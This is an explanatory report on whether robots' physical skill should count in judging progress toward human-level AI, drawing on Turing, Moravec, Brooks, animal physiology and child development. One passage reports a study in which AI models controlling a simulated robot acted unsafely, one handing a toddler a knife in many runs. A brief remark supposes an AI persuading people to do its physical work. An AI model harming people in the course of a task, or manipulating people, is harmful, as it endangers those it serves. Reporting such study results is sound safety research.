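# Physical Skill and Intellectual Ability in Judging Progress Toward Human-Level AI

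## How physical and intellectual ability came to be judged separately

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a person can do. Researchers, companies and forecasters use this term, and the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI), to describe how far AI has progressed. They disagree on whether "what a person can do" includes physical work such as cooking, cleaning and carrying, or only intellectual work. The choice greatly affects how close AI seems to human level, because machines have gained physical and intellectual abilities at very different speeds.

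AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it while working with Claude, the company's AI model, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Within a day, Lean's users had run it through several independent checking programs, and they certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

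In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote that no robot could yet reliably do the whole job of laundry, from carrying the basket to the machine and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Clothes are hard to handle because a shirt may be inside out with a sleeve caught under something else, and lifting one corner moves the rest of the cloth. Robots can do parts of the job. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate. It did no other task during the shift and folded 68 percent of what a human worker would have. Neo, a home robot, attempts laundry and other chores through teleoperation, in which a person in a virtual-reality headset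 controls it remotely.

### The terms

Under the broadest definition, human-level AI could do both the physical and the intellectual work that people do. At a small hotel, for example, it could replace a worker who answers guests' emails in the morning and makes the beds in the afternoon, and it could do other people's jobs as well. AGI is a common name for AI with human breadth and skill, but many who use the term mean breadth across cognitive tasks only. Under that narrower definition, the machine would only need to handle the emails, bookings, accounts and other work done on a computer.

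A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in perceiving, remembering, reasoning or communicating rather than in moving a body. Finding rooms for a family of seven in a week when the hotel is nearly full is a cognitive task, even though the clerk has to press some keys to do it, because pressing the keys is not the hard part.

In this report, embodiment means having a body through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and turns aside is embodied, while a chatbot on a phone is not. The body may be simulated, as in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), where Claude models controlled a robot that existed only in software.

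The remaining terms concern what a body does. Motor control is choosing, moment by moment, the forces and movements that carry out an action. In *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI*, a blog essay by a robotics researcher, Harimus (2024) gives the example of someone holding a lunch tray who is bumped from behind and has to steady both body and tray before the food slides off. Locomotion is moving the whole body, as in climbing stairs or running. Manipulation is handling objects with hands or grippers, as in picking up a coffee mug. Harimus points out that this movement has to change if the mug is full to the brim or stuck to the table with spilt honey. An actuator is a motor or other part that turns a control signal into movement, such as the small motor that lowers a car window. Actuators move a robot's joints as muscles move a person's.

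### From Turing's typed test to the computer on the desk

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions two players. In the first version, the players are a man and a woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The players answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away.

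Turing counted it as an advantage of the game that it drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. Even if chemists could make perfect artificial skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. The interrogator may not see or touch the players. They can boast of their strength as much as they like, but nobody can ask them to prove it. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. What remained was conversation, and he thought it broad enough to bring in almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. (The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by a hundred.)

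The physical traits Turing names in this passage are skin, beauty, strength and speed. None of them is a manual skill, and beauty is easier to dismiss as irrelevant to intelligence than sorting a tangled pile of clothes, which requires a person to look, judge and adjust continuously. The game also had a narrower purpose than the idea of human-level AI has now. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly, but he answered that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success in the game was therefore meant as good grounds for treating a machine as a thinker. Turing deliberately left out the question of whether such a machine would match people across the range of things they do.

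Sixteen years later, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute in California began work on a machine that had to think and move. Shakey, which they developed from about 1966 to 1972, was the first general-purpose mobile robot able to reason about its own actions. It had a television camera, sonar range finders and bump detectors, and was named for the way it shook as it moved. An operator might type an instruction to push a block off a platform. Shakey would look around, find the platform and the block, locate a ramp, push the ramp into place, roll up it and push the block off. Earlier robots needed an instruction for each of those steps.

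Shakey's reasoning was ahead of its body from the start. Its planning program, STRIPS, could draw up plans from a short list of actions that included travelling between rooms, opening doors, switching lights, pushing objects, and climbing on and off rigid objects, but the robot could not physically carry out everything on the list. The list did not include picking objects up, although an early design had given the robot two retractable arms.

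AI and robotics then grew into partly separate fields. Harimus describes their overlap as obvious but says that their methods have drifted apart. The AI programs that became famous in the 2020s learn from enormous amounts of data, much of it text and images from the internet, using a great deal of computing power. Robots that stay upright when shoved have relied on entirely different methods. This is a practitioner's account rather than a history of the two fields, and Harimus notes that researchers still dispute many of its points. The separation was never complete, and some laboratories now train robots much as others train language models.

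The separation came partly from an old assumption that perception and movement were simpler than reasoning and not really cognitive. In 1966, as work on Shakey was beginning, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to teach a computer to see in a single summer. Harimus quotes Jacob Browning's explanation that they thought three months would be enough because they took language and reasoning to be the hard part of AI, and seeing to be a matter of feeding input to the part that thinks. The project failed. By the 1980s, several researchers had reversed this ranking with what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that much adult reasoning is easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child.

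For a long time, popular ideas of a fully intelligent machine included physical skill. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, came years later. A machine cannot pass it through typed text alone, because it has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

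In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term AGI became popular among researchers who felt in the late 1990s and early 2000s that their field had become too narrow. Colleagues were building systems for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and these researchers wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone whose research had a more limited aim. By Mitchell's account, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical ability after it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

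Scientific American's brief account of this change gives no dates and doesn't say whose definitions changed, though Minsky's prediction and the coffee test are consistent with it. If Mitchell is right, later definitions of AGI left out physical ability because robotics was making little progress, whereas Turing left it out because he thought it irrelevant to whether a machine could think. Lack of progress is a weaker reason, because leaving out physical ability makes the definition easier to meet without showing whether human-level intelligence requires it.

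The narrower meaning of AGI is now common, and several current AGI scores test only intellectual ability, but nobody has made it official. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which does not specify how much of that work is manual. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which the term is so familiar that people wrongly suppose they share a meaning. Two people can agree on every fact about a theorem prover and a towel-folding robot and still disagree about whether AGI is close.

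### Three questions to keep apart

Some of that disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is whether movement differs in kind from thought, which findings from biology, psychology and engineering can inform. The second is whether movement should count toward human-level AI. The answer depends partly on facts and partly on how someone wants to use the verdict, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of this sort always involve value judgments. The third is whether people who assess AI should report physical and intellectual ability separately, which is a question about measurement and what readers of a score need to know.

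Deciding whether movement is a different kind of thing from thought does not settle the other two questions. Someone can hold that folding a shirt and proving a theorem rely on quite different mechanisms and still insist that a human-level machine must do both, because people do both. An economist might regard skilled movement as a particularly demanding sort of thought, yet leave it out of a forecast because the forecast is about office jobs.

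Whether an ability counts toward human-level AI and whether it is reported separately are also independent choices. Learner drivers in Britain take a theory test on a screen and a practical test on the road. They get a separate result for each and must pass both to get a licence. Examiners can do this without deciding whether knowing the road signs and steering are different kinds of ability. A researcher who wants to exclude robots from the definition of human-level AI may still want robot results published alongside the others, for people who plan factories or care homes.

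The experiment by Bhamidipaty and colleagues gives a reason to report physical and intellectual ability separately. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, presenting each one both as a written hypothetical and as a scene in which the model controlled the simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing but did much worse when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the situations to bring out failures, so this figure does not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. The results do show that a written test can be a poor guide to how the same model acts when it controls a robot. The researchers attribute the failures to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings, which is a cognitive failing by the definition given earlier, so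 someone who thinks moving and thinking are fundamentally one ability has as much reason as anyone to want both results.

Someone can also believe that physical and intellectual ability are distinct without scoring them separately. The owner of a laundry may be sure that recognising the corner of a towel and pinching it are different skills, and still care only about how many towels the robot folds in an hour. The Gobano robot's 68 percent is a similar combined score. It depended on seeing, deciding and gripping, and nobody could tell from the number alone which of them accounted for the missing 32 percent.

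## The view that movement differs in kind from higher thought

Some people who think physical and intellectual ability are distinct go further and hold that physical skill is beside the point in judging AI. Their usual argument starts from animals. A squirrel can run along a branch, leap a gap and land on a twig that bends under its weight, but it will never prove a theorem. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

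1. Many animals move more skilfully than any robot.
2. These animals do no mathematics or science, and they do not plan in language.
3. Skilled movement is therefore not what sets human intelligence apart.
4. Progress toward human-level AI means progress toward what sets human intelligence apart.
5. A robot that moves as well as an animal is therefore no nearer to human-level AI than a clumsy one.

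People often leave the fourth step unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. The first step matters less than it seems to. Robots may overtake animals at some kinds of movement, perhaps starting with running, but the argument would still hold because it requires only that creatures can move superbly without doing mathematics.

### Who argues this way

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the central step in this view, that people trying to replicate intelligence need to understand what makes humans special. He was talking to Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. Sutton had asked why anyone would want to distinguish humans from other animals, and Patel answered that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Patel was defending the importance of learning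 by imitation, not talking about robots, but the same reasoning easily applies to them. Sutton thought the opposite was obvious, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. There is also an evolutionary argument for Sutton's view.

A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought Patel and Sutton were talking about different things, because Patel took science, mathematics and engineering as his model of intelligence while Sutton took the human infant. If the commenter is right, they disagree about the fourth step of the argument rather than about what squirrels can do.

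In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon both read Shakespeare and grease cars, but by 2003 he had lost patience with robots. In a speech at Boston University he called "these stupid little robots" the worst fad in AI and complained that graduate students were spending three years soldering and repairing them, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He gave his reasons in *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003), a newsgroup thread started by a user called rick++. Minsky suggested that the ability to reflect on one's own thinking perhaps most distinguishes people from their animal relatives. Robot builders had hoped to work up from simple jobs to hard ones, but in his opinion they never got far past the simple ones. Better results could answer the part of his objection that concerns robotics' poor results.

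In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. He was replying to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who wanted to build AI up from mobile robots. Etzioni proposed "softbots" instead, programs that act inside real software such as an operating system or a database. A softbot still has to plan with incomplete information, but its makers can skip the problems of seeing and moving, which Etzioni considered difficult but peripheral. He assumed that they are peripheral, while the animal argument tries to prove it.

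On internet forums about AI risk, some writers call progress in robotics mostly irrelevant to their forecasts of AGI, and several current definitions of AGI likewise leave out the body. These forum writers worry about a system that reasons and plans well, since it might persuade people to do its physical work. One of them nevertheless grants that highly capable robots would be evidence that AGI was close, and that the lack of them is evidence that it is not. Anyone who grants this has given up the strict form of the argument, which holds that a robot's skill at moving is irrelevant to how close AGI is.

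### Stepping without the higher brain

Experiments on cats suggest that an animal does not need the higher parts of its brain to walk. If it did, it would be hard to maintain that walking and thinking differ in kind.

In the early twentieth century, the leading physiologist of movement, Charles Sherrington, regarded walking as a chain of reflexes in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. Thomas Graham Brown, who worked in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, published an experiment in 1911 that contradicted this view (described in Calabrese and Marder, 2026, *Blue plaque review series*). He cut the sensory nerve roots of a cat's hind legs, so that no sensation from the muscles could reach the spinal cord, and paralysed every hind-leg muscle except the pair he was recording. He then severed the spinal cord, which disconnected the legs from the brain and also served as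 the stimulus. The two muscles contracted in turn, moving the ankle as in stepping. The movement was nearly the same as the one he saw in cats with intact sensory nerves.

The rhythm therefore came from the spinal cord. Physiologists now call such a circuit a central pattern generator. Graham Brown proposed that two groups of nerve cells, one that bends the leg and one that straightens it, suppress each other. His later study of stepping in cat fetuses suggested that this arrangement is inborn. Most of his contemporaries ignored him, and the idea took hold only after 1961. That year, Donald Wilson removed all sensory input from the wings of locusts and found that the wings still beat in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly, when wind blew on the insects' heads.

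Graham Brown's cat did not walk, since only two of its hind-leg muscles were working. In 1966 Mark Shik and colleagues made decerebrate cats walk by electrically stimulating one region of the midbrain, as Sherman, Fuller and colleagues recount in *Anatomical Location of the Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (2015). In a decerebrate cat, a cut through the midbrain separates the higher brain from the brainstem and spinal cord. The stimulated region is about a millimetre across, according to *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region*, and many of the same principles seem to hold in vertebrates from lampreys to humans.

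Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues (2021) extended the finding in *Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats*. They put decerebrate cats on a treadmill with separate belts and stimulated their spinal cords. The cats walked stably with one hind leg stepping forward and the other backward. The evidence in people is more limited. *Automaticity of walking* cites a study by Dimitrijevic and colleagues, who stimulated the spinal cords of adults with complete spinal injuries and produced leg movements resembling walking.

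Healthy animals also seem to walk without much help from the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Cerebellar Metabolic Connectivity during Treadmill Walking before and after Unilateral Dopamine Depletion* found that when rats walked on a level treadmill, activation was strongest in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, while most cortical areas were less active than at rest.

All these animals walked on easy surfaces. Graham Brown recognised that a spinal rhythm might be enough for a cat crossing even ground, but that a cat stalking prey over rough terrain would need reflexes to adjust its steps. A hunting cat also has to decide when to walk and which route to take. In the experiments on decerebrate cats, the researchers decided when the animal would walk, and it had no choice of route on the treadmill.

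### Walking machines with no controller

The engineer Tad McGeer, in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), described a machine that walks without a motor or controller. It consists of little more than stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a 2.5 percent slope, it walked at 0.46 metres per second with a stride typical of people.

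McGeer explained the physics with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel keeps only a fraction η of its speed. On level ground, its speed after k impacts is η^k times its starting speed, so it soon stops. On a slope, the wheel regains speed from gravity between impacts. A wheel rolling faster than a certain steady speed loses more at each impact than it regains, and a slower one regains more than it loses, so both approach that steady speed. A small departure from it is multiplied by about η² with each step.

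The two-legged machine behaves similarly. McGeer calculated that on the 2.5 percent slope, a disturbance in its speed shrinks to 70 percent of its size with each step, so about a sixth remains after five steps. This happens without a sensor detecting the disturbance or a program correcting it.

Other engineers built on this. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) made an 85-centimetre-tall passive walker with knees and arms that walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a two-legged toy that is stable while it walks downhill but falls over in any standing position.

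In *Don't be Fooled by the Robot*, Scaruffi sees good engineering but no intelligence in machines that move in lifelike ways. People have enjoyed such automata for centuries, including a mechanical duck from 1739. He describes a modern toy in which a small robot appears to ride a bicycle. Gears keep the bicycle balanced, and it would stay up just as well without the rider.

He is right about the toy, but the example does not show that movement differs in kind from thought. A pocket calculator divides long numbers without anything most people would call thinking, and few would conclude that arithmetic is not an intellectual ability. When a simple mechanism performs a task, whether arithmetic or walking, it shows that the task can be done without intelligence under those conditions.

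The passive walker is also an incomplete model of human walking. McGeer stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle and found that it took about 1.4 seconds to swing back and forth. In his idealised model, a step takes 0.65 of that time, or about 0.9 seconds. His own steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so he was evidently driving his legs and not just letting them swing. His machine also needed a slope, and he calculated that its gait would become unstable on any slope shallower than 0.8 percent.

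### Children who reason well and can barely move

The cats and the walking machines show movement without higher thought, and some children with spinal muscular atrophy show the reverse. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. Children with type 1, a very severe form, fall ill within their first six months and never learn to sit unsupported, and most can't speak clearly.

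Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a hospital in Milan. The children had taken Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which a child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six alternatives. Normally the child points to the answer. For these children, the examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with an eyebrow, a sound or an eye movement.

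The children's median IQ was 120, above the population average of 100. The more disabled children did as well as the less disabled ones. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a test of movement, and each had an IQ of 110. Thirteen of the children also took a grammar test, and their understanding of sentences was normal.

The figure of 120 may be too high for children with the disease in general. The clinic had seen 74 patients with type 1, and the researchers included only those who were in stable health, had a reliable way to signal yes and no, and had complete records. Raven's matrices also test only one kind of visual reasoning.

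Studies of the disease as a whole have had mixed results. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda et al., 2019) reviewed nine. Three found normal cognitive performance, three found above-average performance in some respects, and three found impairment. The largest study of intelligence among the nine, by von Gontard and colleagues in 2002, tested 96 children and adolescents and found normal intelligence regardless of disease type. However, only 18 of them had type 1, and some of those were borderline cases.

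Cognitive impairment appeared mainly in studies that included children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy. In one, 12 children with type 1 and 12 healthy children matched pairs of pictures, letters and numerals by looking at them, while an eye tracker recorded their answers. The groups were equally accurate on the easiest task, but the children with the disease were slower and less accurate on the three harder ones. Some may have done worse because they were not used to the eye tracker. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) adds two case reports of impairment.

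Even if many children with type 1 have cognitive difficulties, the ones who reason normally show that a person can think well without moving well. An 11-year-old who solves these puzzles better than most children of the same age clearly has human-level intelligence. This is the best evidence for the animal argument's third step, because it concerns people rather than cats or machines.

The disease damages the last link between the brain and the muscles, though. Sensation is normal, and the parts of the brain that plan movement may be intact. Reasoning can evidently develop without working muscles, but evidence from these children doesn't establish whether it shares brain machinery with the control of movement.

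### Separate abilities can both be intelligence

Even if reasoning and movement ran on entirely separate machinery, it wouldn't follow that only reasoning is intelligence. A stroke can take away someone's speech but leave them able to find their way home. People don't conclude from this that language or navigation isn't part of intelligence.

The animal argument avoids this objection only through its fourth step, that an ability counts only if it distinguishes humans from animals. This rule excludes too much, because animals see, remember and recognise their companions, and a machine that could do none of these things would fall well short of a person's abilities. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, holds that chimpanzees certainly have concepts and that dogs may have elements of them. If he is right, the rule excludes even having concepts.

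Movement and higher thought also partly share the same brain structures. Neurologists long thought of the cerebellum mainly as an organ for coordinating movement. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, working memory and spatial tasks, and some had flattened emotions or behaved inappropriately. The changes were most marked after damage to the posterior lobe, toward the back, and slight after damage to the anterior lobe. The most active area in the walking rats was at the front, so some parts of the cerebellum may be more involved in movement and others in thought. Twenty patients are too few to map these parts in detail, but their symptoms are evidence against the assumption that a brain structure important for movement has no part in reasoning.

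The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer also challenge the separation. Most twentieth-century writers on skilled action thought that a person could be skilled at something without knowing facts about it. Their best evidence was H.M., a patient who could not form lasting memories of new events but still improved with practice at motor tasks. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) distinguish skill from motor acuity, the precision with which someone carries out a chosen action. Acuity may improve without knowledge, as H.M.'s did, but they argue that skill also requires knowing enough to choose the right action. A tennis player, for example, needs a steady arm and also needs to know which of the opponent's shots is weak. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, agrees, arguing that athletes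 rely on such knowledge to keep improving.

Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, reply that this account appears to contradict itself. In their reading, Stanley and Krakauer can make skill depend on knowledge only by first treating the two as independent and giving one priority. Van Dijk and Bongers recommend theories that give neither priority. Their reply doesn't help someone who wants to exclude movement from intelligence, because that person also ranks knowledge above skill. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think neither side of the wider dispute has explained what practice adds to a person's knowledge or how information relates to the variability of movement.

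Whichever side is right, the dispute is about skills that people learn and refine, and it has little bearing on the stepping of a decerebrate cat. The biggest mistake in the animal argument is treating that stepping and a surgeon's stitching as the same sort of thing.

### Hands, tools and household work

Kirsh's essay, like Etzioni's, was a reply to Brooks, who held that most intelligent behaviour needs no reasoning with symbols. Kirsh agreed that people can do a startling amount without thought. He arranged human activities along a continuum, with walking, running, juggling and tying shoelaces at one end, and chess and mathematical problem solving at the other. In activities near the walking end, a person can decide what to do next from what they perceive at that moment. He included jigsaw puzzles in this group. Finding the right piece takes visual skill, but placing a piece that fits never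 spoils a later move, so the player doesn't have to think ahead.

Making tea for guests requires thinking ahead. The host has to count the guests, check that there is enough water, tea, cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought simpler control systems could take over the pouring and stirring once everything is laid out. He called animals "notoriously ineffective" at the earlier part, deciding how much of everything to use. Other household jobs also mix planning with simpler physical actions. Someone wrapping a parcel must judge how much paper it needs, and someone putting a new pot in a full refrigerator must work out what to move.

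"Animal-level" therefore describes walking on even ground fairly well, but not housework, since no animal makes tea or sorts laundry. A squirrel or a dog cannot even tie shoelaces, which Kirsh put at the thoughtless end of his continuum. If what counts is what sets humans apart, as the argument holds, then human skill with hands and tools ought to count.

A defender could answer that planning is the only distinctively human part of making tea, and that the rest is gripping and pouring, which an ape could learn. This is plausible for tea but less so for untangling a shirt, where the person has to work out how the cloth is folded while pulling at it. Kirsh left open where the line falls between activity that needs thought and activity that doesn't, and he argued from everyday examples, not measurements. The experiments with cats and passive walkers involved only legs, so they don't help to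 draw that line for hands.

The animal argument holds up for walking, running and similar movements, so someone judging how soon AI will reason as well as people do can reasonably ignore how gracefully a robot crosses a level floor. But the argument gives no reason to ignore a robot that untangled a stranger's laundry and hung it up to dry, because no animal does that.

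## The view that sensing and moving are the larger part of intelligence

An older argument from evolution supports Richard Sutton's view of squirrels and human intelligence. The roboticists Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been doing mathematics for a few thousand. On this view, sensing and moving make up most of intelligence and reasoning is a small, late addition, so a machine that proves theorems but can't clear a table still lacks the larger part.

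### Moravec's paradox

The paradox takes its name from a passage in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in his 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which disputes it.

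*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers came to notice that computers were better at reasoning than at sensing and moving. By 1965, programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. A six-month-old baby did much better. The gap remained in 1991. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, as long as someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

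Moravec explained this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of people's ancestors depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People overlook this skill because every human and most animals have it. The kind of reasoning that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain is not well organised for it, and people are not very good at it, but before computers they had nothing better to compare themselves with. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

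Moravec's clearest example of human weakness was arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits. He finished in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

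He put common sense in that last group too. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Perception and common sense are cognitive by the definition given earlier, and much of what people do without effort involves no movement. The paradox is therefore about the difference between what people do with and without effort, rather than between mind and body.

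### Estimating the brain's computing power

If perception and movement take up most of the brain, a machine that matches them may need about as much computing power as the brain has. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose the retina because biologists understood it well and because robot vision programs did a similar job, detecting edges and motion in images.

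The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on one patch of the image. Moravec took this as a million detections per image, at about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. His estimate from the 1980s had been 10 trillion, a tenth as much, and he had reached it by counting neurons, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

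Moravec checked his new figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

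Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good yardstick. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that it is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too low, but this smaller multiple gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate too high. He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex. Moravec defended the use of volume, arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should favour computation per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

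These methods give results that differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but Moravec needed only a rough figure to make a forecast. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power floods this landscape from the bottom up. He expected cheap machines to have enough power for humanlike robots in the 2020s, and the water to cover the peaks by about the middle of the century.

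Computers became powerful enough roughly when Moravec had predicted. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, with the lower figure matching Moravec's. That is about the power of one H100, a chip used in data centres. Robots still can't do the laundry, so they must have lacked something besides computing power. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this possibility in 1998, writing that many AI researchers believed their programs were held back by a lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not fix. Moravec agreed that human intuition draws on terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he maintained that computing power was what limited progress at the time.

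### Brooks's timeline

Brooks also argued from evolution, but he measured it in years and not in instructions per second. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, gave these approximate dates:

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
| Reptiles | 370 million |
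| Mammals | 250 million |
| Primates | 120 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | under 5,000 |
| Expert knowledge | a few hundred |

Some of the dates are doubtful, including Moravec's claim that agriculture began less than 10,000 years ago. Brooks concluded from the overall pattern that language, problem solving and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He thought moving and sensing were much harder because they took most of evolutionary time to develop.

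The table makes Brooks's case look stronger than it is. About 84 percent of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrate appeared, and he dates photosynthesis, which involves neither sensing nor moving, a billion years after the first single cells. Starting with the vertebrates is fairer. They have been around for about 220 times as long as humans, so most of his contrast remains.

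Brooks considered another possible explanation for the same dates, that everything sped up once evolution had produced symbols. Symbols would then be the crucial invention, and AI researchers could start with them. He rejected this because mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots whose behaviour was tied directly to their sensors. He argued that a robot's symbols will not match what its sensors and motors do unless engineers build up from sensing and acting. His evidence came from robotics as it stood in 1990 and could not show how well later symbol-using machines would perform.

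### A robot built in layers

Shakey, the Stanford robot, first built a description of its surroundings and then planned what to do. Brooks wanted to avoid building such a description. His robots had several layers of simple control programs. Each layer connected sensing to movement and could work without the layers above it. He called this the subsumption architecture, because each new layer takes in, or subsumes, the behaviour of the ones below.

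Allen, the first of these robots, had sonar sensors and could measure how far it had travelled. Its bottom layer kept it from hitting things. This layer treated each sonar echo as a force that pushed Allen away and weakened with the square of the distance. If the combined force was strong enough, Allen moved in the direction of that force. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away.

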